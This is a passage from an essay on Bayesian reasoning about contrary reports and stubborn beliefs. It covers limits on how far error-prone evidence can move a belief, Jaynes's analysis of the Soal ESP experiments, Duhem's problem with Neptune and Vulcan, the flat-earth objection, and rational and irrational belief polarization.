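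*A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) gives testimony much more weight. In its model, even after a great many people have testified to a common event, a single testimony to an uncommon one should give the uncommon event a probability of 0.5. The paper argues from this that scientists should be more open to strange results. But the model assumes that a mistake is equally likely whether the event is common or uncommon, and the phone call and the bet cast doubt on that assumption. People have more reasons to claim falsely that a man walked on water than that he took the ferry.

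Still, the worry behind the paper is fair. Hume says that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of water freezing "reasoned justly". The prince was wrong, though, and a rule for weighing reports should let someone in his position eventually discover the mistake.

### How far one report can move a belief

The lottery shows which number we need. Let *B* be a confident belief and *R* a report that tells against it. Call *e* the probability that this report would appear even though the belief is true. The likelihood ratio in favour of the alternative is then

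$$\frac{P(R \mid \neg B)}{P(R \mid B)} \le \frac{1}{e}$$

because the top of the fraction is a probability and can't exceed 1. So one report can shift the odds by a factor of at most 1/*e*.

This ceiling holds however extreme the report's statistics are. A study may report that chance alone would produce its data once in a billion billion attempts. That figure is valid only if the equipment worked, nobody mixed up the files and the researchers were honest. If there is a one in a thousand chance that such a failure produced the result, *e* is one in a thousand plus one in a billion billion. A bigger sample shrinks only the second number, which was already too small to matter.

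Suppose you hold a belief at odds of a million to one, and a report contradicts it. Before seeing the report, you would have put the chance of such a report appearing in error, *e*, at 1 in 1,000. The report can raise the odds for the alternative from 1 in a million to at most 1 in 1,000, so your credence in the belief falls from 99.9999% to no lower than about 99.9%. If the belief is true, the report is wrong, so you should now be at least about 99.9% sure that the report is wrong. You are right to think there is a mistake somewhere, even if you can't find it.

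You can reasonably dismiss the first report, but it should still cut the odds in favor of your belief by a factor of a thousand, from a million to one to a thousand to one. If a second, equally strong report arrives whose errors would be independent of the first's, the odds become even. A third such report makes the alternative a thousand times more likely than your belief. You should then abandon the belief, even though your standards haven't changed.

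All of this depends on *e*, which the lottery example suggests estimating in two steps. If perhaps one laboratory result in 20 contains a serious error, and only one serious error in 50 would produce a striking result in this direction, then *e* is 1/20 × 1/50, or 1 in 1,000. The second step does not lower the estimate for fraud, because a cheat aims for the striking result.

How the report reached you also matters. Suppose a thousand people run the same experiment, each has a one in a thousand chance of getting a spectacular result by mistake, and you only hear about spectacular results. Even if there is nothing to find, you have a 63% chance of hearing about at least one. For you, *e* is therefore 0.63, and the report can't even double the odds. Similarly, as with Fantl's clever arguments, a persuasive film like the flat-earth one from the beginning was nearly certain to exist whether or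 not the earth is flat. Video sites also show the most gripping films to the people most likely to watch them.

### Reports that share a source of error

Three reports were enough to overturn a belief held at a million to one, but only because an error in one made an error in the others no more likely. Witnesses who have read the same newspaper or talked to each other may make the same mistake, as may laboratories that bought the same faulty instrument. People who say that aliens abducted them often describe similar captors, but they may have watched similar television programmes.

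Let *c* be the probability that, although the belief is true, a common cause of error exists that would produce all the reports at once. If there is no common cause, which has probability 1 − *c*, each report still has its own chance *e* of being wrong. So if the belief is true, the probability of getting *n* contrary reports is *c* + (1 − *c*)*e*ⁿ, and together they can shift the odds by at most

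$$\frac{1}{c + (1-c)\,e^{n}}$$

As the reports accumulate, *e*ⁿ shrinks towards zero but *c* stays where it was. The factor never exceeds 1/*c*.

Take the same belief at a million to one, the same *e* of 1 in 1,000, and a common cause with a probability of only 1 in 100,000. These are the best odds that the alternative can reach:

| Contrary reports | If all errors are independent | If a common cause has probability 1 in 100,000 |
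|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,000 | about 1 to 1,010 |
| 2 | even | about 1 to 11 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 1 | about 1 to 10 |
| 10 | 10²⁴ to 1 | about 1 to 10 |

The common cause barely affects the weight of the first report, because ordinary mistakes are a hundred times more likely, but by the third report it is all that matters. A thousand more reports of the same sort would then add practically nothing, and the believer could stay about 91% confident despite them.

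This gives a believer a powerful excuse, but it is a good one only if *c* is realistic. A flat-earther who thinks that NASA controls all the pictures of the globe has given *c* a very high value, and the formula doesn't prevent this.

Too much agreement between test results can be a sign that the tests are unreliable. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, imagine a Roman pot dug up in Britain that is equally likely to be British or Italian. A laboratory test for a trace element is positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones. But 1% of pots, half of them British, come from workshops that added the element to the clay, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. If the pot tests positive five times in a row, the probability that it is British is about 95%. If it tests positive 20 times in a row, the probability is only about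 62%. An ordinary British pot would usually have tested negative a few times by then, so this one probably comes from a workshop that added the element. Those pots are as likely to be Italian as British.

Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to police line-ups. In experiments, witnesses picked out the culprit only 52% of the time when the culprit was present. The model assumes that an innocent suspect has about a 13% chance of being chosen in a fair line-up, and that in a biased one witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. If one in 100 is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% likely, starting from even odds. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law that freed a defendant in a capital case if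 all the judges found him guilty. In their line-up model, with 23 unanimous witnesses and the 1% rate of bias, guilt is barely more likely than innocence.

The odds in the table above level off instead of falling back like this because the ceiling formula generously assumes that the reports were certain to appear if the belief is false. Human witnesses and noisy instruments are never that reliable. If an effect is real but hard to detect, some honest attempts to detect it should fail, so a record with no failures suggests that someone has removed them.

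### Mrs Stewart's telepathy

The physicist E. T. Jaynes applied this kind of reasoning to a famous case in "Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers", a section of his textbook on probability theory. In 1954 the British researchers Samuel Soal and Frederick Bateman published a book about their experiments on extrasensory perception. One of their subjects, Gloria Stewart, tried to identify cards she couldn't see, with a one-in-five chance of guessing each correctly. By chance she should have got about 7,420 right in 37,100 attempts, give or take 77, but the book reports 9,410.

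She was right only 25% of the time, instead of the 20% expected by chance, but the difference is 25.8 standard deviations. If the only possibilities are luck and a telepathic gift that raises her success rate to 25%, the likelihood ratio in favour of the gift is about 10¹³⁶. Jaynes put the prior probability of ESP at around 1 in 10 billion, which is far too high to cancel that ratio, so the result should have convinced him, but it didn't.

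Jaynes points out that there were other possible explanations besides luck and telepathy. Someone might have made mistakes in the records. Mrs Stewart might have cheated for fun with a small mirror. The researchers might have left out the days when she did badly, or invented the whole thing. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", including the innocent ones, and he considered each of them more likely in advance than telepathy. Deception could produce the published figures about as easily as telepathy could, so the figures barely change the relative odds of the two, and deception remains more likely.

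Suppose that before the experiment you assign a probability of 99.9% to luck, 0.1% to deception and Jaynes's 1 in 10 billion to telepathy, and that telepathy and deception would make the result equally likely.

- If the result is 10 times likelier on either of them than by luck, your credence in deception rises to about 1%. Luck is still by far the best explanation.
- If it is a million times likelier, deception rises to 99.9% and telepathy to about 1 in 10 million.
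- If it is 10¹³⁶ times likelier, luck is out of the question. Deception is now practically certain, and telepathy is still at about 1 in 10 million.

The stronger the data, the surer Jaynes became that something was wrong with them. Past a certain point, extra strength is irrelevant. Jaynes mentions that a common shortcut in the calculation would have exaggerated the evidence for Mrs Stewart by a factor of more than a hundred million, but this would not have changed what he believed.

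Jaynes's claim that reports like this have the opposite effect from the one intended needs a qualification. In the example, they raise credence in telepathy a thousandfold, from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 10 million. That increase is exactly the ceiling of 1/*e*, where *e* is the 0.1% assigned to deception. The reports would lower credence in telepathy only if deception predicted them better than telepathy did, as the biased line-up predicts unanimous witnesses better than a fair one.

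Jaynes notes that later evidence supported the suspicion of deception. The most damaging was Betty Markwick's 1978 study, in the *Proceedings of the Society for Psychical Research*, of Soal's work with another star subject, Basil Shackleton. Soal had used lists of random digits to choose the target cards. Markwick found stretches of digits that repeated earlier stretches with a few extra digits added, and the extra digits tended to coincide with Shackleton's correct guesses. When she removed them, his scores dropped to about chance. This was Shackleton's data and not Mrs Stewart's, but Soal ran both series of experiments, so the evidence against one makes the other hard to trust.

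The sceptics were right about Soal, but one success doesn't show that their way of reasoning is safe. Jaynes himself points out that educated people once rejected reports of meteorites on much the same grounds. He concludes that people who are reasoning perfectly well can disbelieve someone who is telling the truth.

### Explanations thought of after the result

Nobody can list in advance every way an experiment might go wrong. People think of explanations like the mirror and the extra digits after they have seen the result and want to know what caused it. But someone who can invent new explanations at will, and decide afterwards how likely they were, never has to give up a belief.

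Dynomight's blog post *good if make prior after data instead of before* defends adding explanations after seeing the data. In its example, someone starts at even odds on whether aliens are on Earth, then considers odd reports from pilots and many videos, all of them blurry. This evidence is equally hard to explain with or without aliens, so the person stays at 50%, which seems crazy.

The solution is to divide the possibilities more finely. The 50% chance that there are no aliens splits into 41% for a world where people don't imagine them and 9% for one where they do. The 50% chance that there are aliens splits into 49% for aliens who would leave obvious traces and 1% for aliens who permit blurry videos but never a good one. The evidence rules out the 41% and 49% cases. That leaves 9% for no aliens and 1% for aliens, so the probability of aliens is 10%.

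Hardly anyone would have divided up the possibilities this way without having seen the videos. dynomight allows this only if you give each new possibility the probability you would have given it beforehand. One critic replied in the comments that the results no longer have the guarantees that make Bayesian reasoning attractive, and that a believer in aliens could divide up the possibilities differently. The critic recommends splitting the data, using one part to think of explanations and the other to test them.

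Both have a point. There is nothing wrong with thinking of an explanation late, since the cable that made neutrinos appear to outrun light was faulty before anyone thought to check it. But when you need an explanation today, it is hard to judge honestly how plausible you would have found it last week. Some further checks can help.

When you think of a new way a result could be wrong, its probability should usually come out of what you had already set aside for unknown errors. If you thought there was one chance in a thousand that an error would produce this result, the chance of a loose cable is part of that thousandth, because imagining a specific error doesn't make error more likely. You may decide that a thousandth was too low because you hadn't realised how easily cables come loose, but then you should also raise it for every experiment with similar cables, including those whose results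 you like.

The explanation should also have consequences that you can check. If someone inserted digits into Soal's lists, the lists should contain traces of this, and Markwick found them. If the inspector opens the cabinet and the cable is loose, the report no longer counts for much and your credence can return to about where it started. If the cable is tight, you have to give up the probability you assigned to that explanation. Someone making excuses doesn't check, or blames another cable when the first one turns out to be tight.

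Suppose you hold a belief at odds of a million to one, and a contrary report arrives that you correctly judge 99.9% likely to be an error. Your odds should fall to a thousand to one, and the report should keep counting against the belief until you learn something new about it. The mistake is to dismiss the report as an error and go back to a million to one before considering the next. You could dismiss a hundred reports this way, and each step would look reasonable, but the mistake grows with each one. If the reports are independent, you should have changed your mind at the third. Ye warned against this mistake with the example of the sloppy newspaper reporter.

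The philosopher Deborah Mayo doubts that assigning probabilities to errors is much use. In her post *Statistics and ESP research (Diaconis)* and the discussion under it, she argues that researchers need to know which specific tricks and blunders have spoiled earlier experiments and how to rule them out next time. If someone seems to produce photographs by psychic power, keeping him away from the film is more useful than arguing about the prior probability that he switched it. One of her readers replies that the Bayesian approach can accommodate all of this, because it requires us to consider every hypothesis that could explain the data, including flaws in the experiment.

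Mayo is right about what to do in the laboratory, and a single number for *e* does hide a lot of detail. But people who only read about experiments can't repeat them with better precautions, and they have to decide how much to believe now. For them, a rough guess at *e* is better than treating it as zero, as people do when they take a published significance level at face value.

### Making a report harder to explain away

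Researchers who want others to believe a surprising result can work on *e* and *c* directly. Jaynes had to do this after he and G. L. Bretthorst developed a way to estimate frequencies in noisy signals that was several orders of magnitude better than the standard method. He thinks everyone would have believed them at once if they had claimed a 50% improvement, but when they reported the real one, people took them for charlatans. They won the doubters over by giving away the computer programs, so that anyone could try the method on any data they chose.

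Open data and programs help because critics can check them for errors. If *e* was 1 in 1,000 and critics would catch nine errors out of ten, a report that passes their inspection has an *e* of about 1 in 10,000 and can shift the odds ten times as far. This works only if critics actually look. A data file that nobody has downloaded is weak evidence, although a cheat might be less inclined to post one.

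Some errors don't show up in the data. The statistician Persi Diaconis, who was also a professional magician, had contact with more than a dozen paranormal experiments over ten years. In the 1978 article that Mayo's post quotes, he says that published records often hide the worst problems, such as cheating by the subject or cues that the experimenter gives without noticing. These are discovered when a skilled independent observer is present, so Diaconis wanted magicians and psychologists to attend such experiments regularly. Physicists know how instruments fail but usually have no practice in spotting sleight of hand.

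He also complains about experiments with "multiple end points", where the researchers don't say in advance what will count as success. If a result can look impressive in 50 ways, error and luck have 50 chances to produce one. Naming a single outcome beforehand makes the experiment more like the lottery report, where a false result would have to match one particular number.

A hostile observer is especially valuable because of *c*, the chance of a common cause of error. Ten teams of enthusiasts may all be misled by a shared method, teacher or wish for the result to be true. A sceptic who gets the same result probably doesn't share the wish. For the same reason, a new team adds most when it uses different equipment and a different method. If the chance of a common cause is 1 in 100,000, even a thousand teams using one method could shift the odds by a factor of at most 100,000. Suppose a second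 group of teams uses an unrelated method, with its own 1 in 100,000 chance of a common cause of error. Both groups can then be wrong together only if both common causes occur, or if one occurs alongside an unlikely run of separate mistakes, so together they could shift the odds by a factor of nearly 10 billion. No number of reports from the first group alone could overturn the belief held at a million to one, but reports from both groups could leave the odds at almost 10,000 to 1 against it.

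Someone with Jaynes's prior against telepathy would still only have reached about even odds. For him, the researchers would need a third method.

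## Who takes the blame when a prediction fails, and whether flat-earthers may use the same defence

Suppose you stand on a beach with your eyes two metres above a calm sea and look at a lighthouse 20 km away. If the Earth is a globe and light travels in straight lines, the curve of the water should hide roughly the lowest 17 metres of the tower. But you can see part of that section, and your telescope is working properly. A flat-earther might film this as proof that the Earth is flat. The prediction depended on both claims, however, and the claim that light travels in straight lines is false here. Air usually bends light slightly downwards, which leaves only about 14 metres hidden on an average day, and the bending is stronger when warm air lies over cold water.

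The claim that light travels in straight lines was an auxiliary assumption, a background assumption we need to get a prediction from a belief. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists can only test hypotheses in groups. When a prediction fails, they learn that at least one hypothesis in the group is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to all our beliefs, and held that we could keep any one of them if we changed enough of the others.

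Logically, a believer can always blame a failed prediction on something other than the belief, but how reasonable that is is a matter of degree. In *Duhem's problem revisited* (2020), Dietrich and Honenberger treat this as a question about confirmation, asking how the result should affect the standing of the hypothesis and of the auxiliary assumption.

### Dividing the blame

Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science, published an answer in 2001. Call the belief *h*, the auxiliary *a* and the failed prediction *d*. Then

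$$P(h \mid d) = P(h)\,\frac{1 - P(a \mid h)}{1 - P(a \mid h)\,P(h)}$$

where *P(a | h)* is how confident you would be in the auxiliary if you took the belief for granted. The formula assumes that the failure rules out one combination, a true belief with a true auxiliary, and that you would have expected the failure equally strongly on every other combination.

Suppose you start out 90% confident in the belief and 60% confident in the auxiliary, and the two are independent.

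| | Before the failure | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief true, auxiliary true | 54% | 0% |
| Belief true, auxiliary false | 36% | 78% |
| Belief false, auxiliary true | 6% | 13% |
| Belief false, auxiliary false | 4% | 9% |

Your credence in the belief falls to 78% and your credence in the auxiliary assumption to 13%. The auxiliary takes most of the blame only because you were less sure of it to begin with. If you had been 95% sure of it, your credence in the belief would have fallen to 31%.

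The result depends heavily on how likely you assume the failure was under the other combinations. If the failure would occur only one time in ten when the auxiliary alone is at fault, your credence in the belief falls to 26%. If the failure was certain given a bad auxiliary and a true belief, but would occur only half the time if the belief were false, your credence ends up at 88%. The lottery report raised the same issue. A ruler with a worn end can explain a wrong measurement, but it can't easily explain one that is wrong by a factor of ten.

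The formula is simpler in odds. A failure multiplies the odds on the belief by the chance that the auxiliary is false, which is 0.4 here, so they go from 9 to 1 down to 3.6 to 1. Suppose two more predictions fail, and each time you have to blame a new auxiliary of which you were also 60% confident. The odds fall to 1.44 to 1 and then to 0.58 to 1, which leaves your credence in the belief at 37%. It falls this far because the belief needs all three excuses to be right, and each had a 40% chance.

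A single excuse that covers every failure would protect your belief much better. Suppose the auxiliary is that the people who publish the results are honest. After the first failure, your credence in the belief is 78% as before, and if the belief is true, those people are liars. Their lying would also explain every later failure, so your credence stays at 78%. Because this common cause of error has a probability of 0.4, the failures can never shift the odds by more than a factor of 2.5.

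Conspiracy theories are attractive partly because one conspiracy can explain away several failed predictions. In *How to never be wrong*, the psychologist Samuel Gershman (2018) gives the example of Holocaust deniers, who have to explain why the Jewish population of Europe fell by six million. If they say the missing people emigrated, they have to explain the immigration statistics, and if they say someone falsified the statistics, they have to explain why. A single conspiracy could explain all of this, but it would have to be much bigger than the one they started with, and a bigger conspiracy is less probable in advance.

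### A planet that was there and one that wasn't

By the 1840s, astronomers had known for decades that Uranus did not move quite as Newton's law of gravity required. The prediction of its path also depended on the assumption that they knew about everything massive enough to disturb it. In 1845 and 1846, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to explain the discrepancy. In September 1846, Johann Galle looked where Le Verrier had told him to and found Neptune within a degree of the predicted position.

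The proposal that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus was an excuse made to protect Newton's law, and Gershman points out that philosophers rather disapprovingly call such excuses "ad hoc hypotheses". But it also predicted where the planet would be. An undiscovered planet that had nothing to do with Uranus, lying somewhere along the band of sky where planets travel, would have had about a 1 in 180 chance of being within a degree of that spot.

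Le Verrier then tried the same thing with Mercury, whose orbit rotates around the Sun slightly faster than Newton's law predicts. He proposed another planet, Vulcan, even closer to the Sun. Many astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died in 1877 convinced that it existed. But nobody could reliably find it where it should have been, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's motion without an extra planet, which showed that this time Newton's law was at fault.

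Le Verrier's proposal of Vulcan was reasonable, as his proposal of Neptune had been. Newton's law had an enormous record of success, and the discovery of Neptune had made a hidden planet a more plausible explanation than before. But astronomers soon had evidence for Neptune that would have convinced someone who had never heard of the problem with Uranus. For Vulcan they only ever had disputed sightings, and each failed search should have made a hidden planet a little less plausible.

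The defence of the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light, had even less support. After Albert Michelson and Edward Morley reported experiments that seemed to contradict the ether theory, George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that the ether had electrical effects of precisely the size needed to account for the results. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made refutation central to science, complained that this "merely served to restore agreement between theory and experiment". On the Bayesian account, it is acceptable to invent a hypothesis to explain a failed prediction, but the hypothesis starts out improbable and stays improbable unless it has further consequences that people can check.

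### Do people reason like this, and does the formula help?

Ordinary people protect their beliefs in similar ways, even as children. Gershman cites research on children who believe that the Earth is flat. When told that it is round, some conclude that it is round like a disc. Other children think that every block balances at its middle, and when given a block weighted at one end, they say it can't be balanced.

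Gershman's main claim is that this kind of stubbornness doesn't by itself show that someone is irrational. A person who is confident in a belief, and who tends to think of auxiliary explanations that closely fit the surprise, will keep the belief after a failed prediction, as Strevens's formula requires. Gershman argues that people do tend to think of such explanations. In one experiment, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it, instead of concluding that it was unreliable. In another, adults made up rules for picking out numbers between 1 and 1,000, and 83% of their rules covered a fifth of the numbers or fewer. If people expect causes to be few and dependable, the explanations left after a surprise will be ones that made the surprise nearly certain.

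Gershman acknowledges that motivated reasoning could produce many of the same results, and he calls it an unresolved question whether people are rational in this way. When psychologists have measured people's priors and compared their conclusions with Bayes' rule, they have typically found that people use both the prior and the evidence but weight them incorrectly. As of 2018, nobody had made this comparison systematically for auxiliary hypotheses.

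Mayo's *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* makes the stronger objection that the formula doesn't settle which hypothesis to blame. If one person starts out trusting the theory and another the instrument, both can apply the formula perfectly and blame different things. Yet Mayo points out that scientists regularly do find out what went wrong. In the 1920s Hans Pettersson's assistants reported flashes on a screen, which indicated that atoms were emitting particles, but Ernest Rutherford's assistants saw no such flashes. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick settled the dispute without anyone having to agree on a prior for the assistants' reliability. He had Pettersson's assistants watch under conditions in which there could be no particles, and they reported flashes at the same rate.

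Other critics think Duhem misdescribed auxiliaries. Dethier (2019), in *How to do Things With Theory*, argues that they are tools, which we should judge by whether they are reliable for the job, rather than premises that have to be true. For example, the assumption that light travels in straight lines is false, but it is reliable enough for measuring a field, though not for sighting a lighthouse 20 km away. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) instead defends Popper's approach, arguing that scientists can test an auxiliary too and take its record into account.

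These objections are less damaging than they look, because the result of testing an auxiliary should determine *P(a | h)*. After Chadwick's test, a Bayesian would have put the reliability of those assistants near zero. But Mayo is right that the formula on its own gives no incentive to run the test, and someone who only wants an excuse can do the calculation without testing the auxiliary.

### The answer to the flat-earth objection

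Both viewers who say "it must be faked" can put their reasoning in Strevens's terms, where the auxiliary is that the film is genuine. The round-earther and the flat-earther use the same formula to keep their beliefs and blame the film. If only one of them is reasonable, the difference must be in the numbers each is entitled to use.

A prior sums up earlier evidence, so it deserves only as much weight as that evidence supports. Thomas Kelly offers a good test of this in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, which is that the order in which you meet the evidence shouldn't matter. Suppose you think a claim is 50% likely, and two equally reliable authorities give opposite verdicts, each of which should shift the odds by a factor of 20. By Bayes' rule you end up back at 50%, whichever you hear first. But if you dismiss contrary evidence as soon as you are 95% confident, you will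 end up 95% confident that the claim is true or 95% confident that it is false, depending on which authority you heard first.

A flat-earther can ask whether he would still dismiss the satellite film if he had seen all the evidence in a different order. Most of the people Landrum interviewed had seen the ordinary evidence first, and the videos that converted them should hardly have changed their odds, since such videos would exist whether or not the Earth is flat. They are now very confident that it is flat, but they can't point to evidence that would have raised their confidence that far.

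Most of us learned that the earth is round as small children, and a child of flat-earthers might have learned the opposite. But the round-earth belief has since had a great many chances to fail. One is the flight from Sydney to Santiago, which takes about 13 hours. On the usual flat-earth map, with the North Pole in the middle, that route is about 25,000 km long and would take an airliner about 28 hours.

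The flight to Santiago also shows how many people a flat-earther has to disbelieve. A round-earther can dismiss one film by assuming that its maker was dishonest or careless, but a flat-earther has to disbelieve pilots, surveyors, sailors, passengers who have timed the flight, and space agencies, some of which belong to governments that would love to expose each other. Even if each group had a 50% chance of joining the cover-up once the previous ones had joined, which is very generous to the flat-earther, the chance that 20 groups had all joined would be only about one in a million.

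The flat-earther can avoid this multiplication by supposing that a single power has controlled all the groups from the start. Once he has this all-purpose excuse, further evidence from those groups can't count against his belief. But given what is in every atlas, the Earth can be flat only if there has been some gigantic deception or mistake. His credence in a flat Earth therefore can't reasonably be higher than his credence in that deception or mistake, and he needs some reason to believe in the deception or mistake besides his belief in a flat Earth.

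The two excuses also differ in whether they can be tested. If air bends light, how much of the lighthouse is hidden should change with the temperature of the air over the water, which anyone with a telescope can check. If a flat-earth film is a fake or a blunder, carefully repeating its measurement in the same place should give a different result. But the assumption that NASA fakes whatever it publishes would fit any picture NASA might release, so no picture can support it. When the flat-earther does make a definite prediction, such as the length of a flight, it fails and he needs another excuse.

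So the first viewer can be right to dismiss the film even though the second is wrong to. The objection goes wrong at step 3, where it treats strength of belief as sufficient, and at step 5, because even a well-founded credence allows someone to explain away only so many independent reports. A round-earther who met as many good reports against their view as the flat-earther has would have to change their mind too.

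### What a critic can still say

This answer relies on evidence that a sufficiently distrustful person rejects. Someone who has believed since childhood that one hidden group runs the schools, the newspapers and the airlines will think that the 20 groups were never independent and that the hidden group also produced the Santiago flight times. Gershman quotes the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, who observe that such people are unlikely to listen to debunkers because the debunkers may themselves be "agents or dupes" of the conspirators. Each step of this reasoning seems as valid to them as ours does to us.

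We can't refute this person with probability theory, because Bayes' rule doesn't determine priors. We can say that his starting point is bizarre and he is mistaken about the world, but we can't show him an error in his arithmetic.

This position is hard to hold consistently, though. Somebody who distrusts every institution that much has no good reason to trust a stranger with a video channel, who could also be working for the hidden group. Consistent distrust should leave him with no idea what shape the Earth is. To be confident that it is flat, he has to trust some sources and not others, and then we can ask how he chose them. He may answer that the ground looks flat, but it would also look flat on a large globe.

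### How the same evidence can push people apart

Disagreements of this kind needn't shrink when both sides see the same evidence. Jaynes, whose treatment of Mrs Stewart's telepathy depended on the possibility of deception, later applied the idea to public controversies. The blog post *converging and diverging views* (2009) reproduces the opening of his discussion. Jaynes says that shared information brings opinions together in special cases but not in general, contrary to what many people expect. From the news we learn that a reporter has claimed that something happened, so two people who trust the reporter differently learn different things.

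In his example, Mr N announces that a drug is unsafe, and three people react. *Aumann's Agreement Revisited* quotes two of the reactions, measured in decibels, a logarithmic scale for odds. Mr B already thought the drug dangerous, and the announcement strengthens his opinion by 5.3 decibels, changing his odds by a factor of about 3.4. Mr C thinks N is a rascal who would say such a thing whatever the facts, and his odds change by 0.005 decibels, or about one part in a thousand.

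Mr A trusts N. Suppose that he and Mr C both began 90% sure that the drug was safe, and that A thinks the announcement 100 times likelier if the drug is unsafe. After hearing it, A is only about 8% sure that the drug is safe, while C is still almost exactly 90% sure, so the same news has made them disagree. If B began at 10%, he is now at about 3%, so he and A have gone from opposite opinions to nearly the same one.

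A and C both moved towards thinking the drug unsafe, though C barely moved. Jaynes also thought that a suspect claim could make people less confident that it was true, as with Mrs Stewart's scores. A commenter on the blog post objected that even a dishonest opponent is at least slightly more likely to make a claim if it is true, if only because lying is risky, so the claim should never lower your credence in it.

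This is usually right, but there are exceptions. Suppose a bank announces that its finances are sound, and two customers both start out 80% confident that they are. The first thinks that half of sound banks make such announcements and only 5% of failing ones do, so this customer's credence rises to 98%. The second thinks that perhaps 10% of sound banks make them, while 40% of failing banks do so to calm people down, so this customer's credence falls to 50%. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, but they move in opposite directions because they disagree about how banks behave. People who agree about how likely the evidence is on each hypothesis must move in the same direction.

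Jern, Chang and Kemp, in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, use diagrams of how hypotheses and data depend on each other to show when two reasonable people with opposing beliefs should both become more confident and when they shouldn't. Gershman describes how they apply this to a 1979 experiment on capital punishment, in which supporters and opponents read the same two studies and each side became more confident. Readers who think that researchers slant their findings may take an unwelcome study mainly as evidence of that slant.

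Distrust can also grow by reasonable steps. Suppose two people each give N a 50% chance of being honest and a 50% chance of being a scaremonger who calls every drug unsafe. One is 90% confident that a drug is safe and the other only 10%. After N announces that it is unsafe, the first person's confidence that N is honest falls to 9%, and the second's to 47%. The first person will then give little weight to what N says next, even on another subject, although both trusted him equally at the start.

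Jaynes contrasts this with science, where he thinks colleagues are right to trust each other because results very rarely turn out to be wrong. That sounds too optimistic, even for physics. He also says it isn't obvious that distrust alone can keep political opponents from ever agreeing. It can if all their information passes through people one of them distrusts, but usually they can find something to check for themselves.

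### Finding more faults in what you don't want to hear

Kelly looks at another way people's opinions can diverge. Unlike the dogmatist in Kripke's puzzle, who ignores unwelcome evidence, people in experiments tend to study it more closely than evidence they welcome. They look for flaws and other explanations, and the flaws they find are often real.

Kelly imagines that Cebes, one of Socrates' companions, doesn't believe in immortal souls and hears Socrates argue for them. In one version, Cebes reasons that the argument must be flawed because its conclusion is false. In another, he suspects a flaw for the same reason, searches harder than he otherwise would, and finds that Socrates has used a word in two senses. His disbelief led him to search harder, but he now rejects the argument because of the flaw, which would be just as good a reason if someone who agreed with Socrates had found it.

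Checking unwelcome evidence more carefully than welcome evidence can badly mislead you, even if every criticism you make is fair. Suppose there are ten studies on each side of a question, and five on each side have a serious flaw. You check the unwelcome ones carefully and catch four of the five bad ones. You skim the welcome ones and catch one. That leaves nine studies for your view and six against it. If each study shifts the odds by a factor of two, the remaining studies favour your view by eight to one, although the original set was balanced. Someone on the other side with the same habits would get eight to one against your view.

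Searching for other explanations has a similar effect. If a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour, a supporter of the death penalty may see no need to look further, while an opponent will wonder what else differs between the two states. Kelly argues that someone who has thought of a good rival explanation should be less impressed by the original one. On this view, the evidence for a divine designer became weaker when Darwin proposed natural selection, even before there was any reason to prefer his explanation. The supporter and the opponent may therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same data, because they have different possible explanations in mind.

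Kelly also suspects that it is reasonable to give surprising results more attention. Scientists spend much more effort on results that conflict with accepted theory than on results that fit it, and it would be strange to tell them to stop.

But anyone who knows about this tendency ought to correct for it. If someone tells you only the bad news about a man called Leopold, you may reasonably think badly of him until you find out that your informant has been leaving out the good news. Similarly, if you know that you scrutinise unwelcome studies more, you can infer that several of the nine you kept are probably as bad as those you threw out. Kelly concludes that people who know about polarization should be less confident of the beliefs that have benefited from it. This seems right, and it also applies to round-earthers, although their belief has so much independent support that they can still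 be very confident of it after the correction.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst goes further in *Rational Polarization* (2023), arguing that a reasonable person may be able to predict which way evidence will push them and still be right to follow it. This appears to violate the conservation of expected evidence, but Dorst thinks the principle fails when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that we can't be sure how we ought to respond to it.

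His main illustration is a word puzzle. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows you some letters with gaps. An English word fits if the coin landed heads, but not if it landed tails. If you find a word, you know the coin landed heads. If you don't, perhaps there is no word, or perhaps you missed it, and it is hard to tell how much your failure means. Suppose you would find the word half the time when there is one, so that you find one in a quarter of all tosses. If your confidence in heads drops only to 45% whenever you fail, your average confidence across all tosses is 59%. Someone who gets a puzzle with a word in it only when the coin lands tails will drift towards tails in the same way.

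The natural reply is that your confidence should drop further after a failed search. Somebody who knows that they find half the words should drop to one in three, which brings the average back to exactly 50%. Dorst can answer that we rarely know how good we are at finding words, let alone flaws in arguments. But we can often learn this from experience, and Salow argued in a 2018 paper on "fishing for compliments" that nobody can set out on an inquiry that they expect to favour the answer they want. If Salow is right, people who can predict this drift in their confidence should already have allowed for it. Dorst's account is most convincing for people who have had no chance to learn which answer their searches favour.

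### Trapped priors

In all the cases so far, people's beliefs can diverge while they still give the evidence some weight. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses the term "trapped prior" for a condition in which even evidence against a belief strengthens it.

The idea comes from theories of perception. We are aware only of a mixture of what our senses supply and what we expect. If you dye white wine red, many people will say it tastes like red wine. Alexander thinks phobias work the same way. Suppose someone who is terrified of dogs spends an hour in a room with a Rottweiler. The dog lies there wagging its tail, but the patient finds the hour horrible and may hear a friendly whine as a growl. They come out with one more terrible experience of dogs, and are more afraid than before. According to Alexander, therapists therefore begin with photographs and then a puppy in a cage, so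 that the first experiences are mild enough to feel safe.

Alexander sees the same pattern in politics, where partisans hear something sinister in even the other side's blandest statements. He argues that the pattern doesn't require emotion. If you have good evidence that there are no polar bears in your part of California, and you combine old beliefs with new experience in a slightly wrong way, you could end up rejecting every sign of a polar bear as fake.

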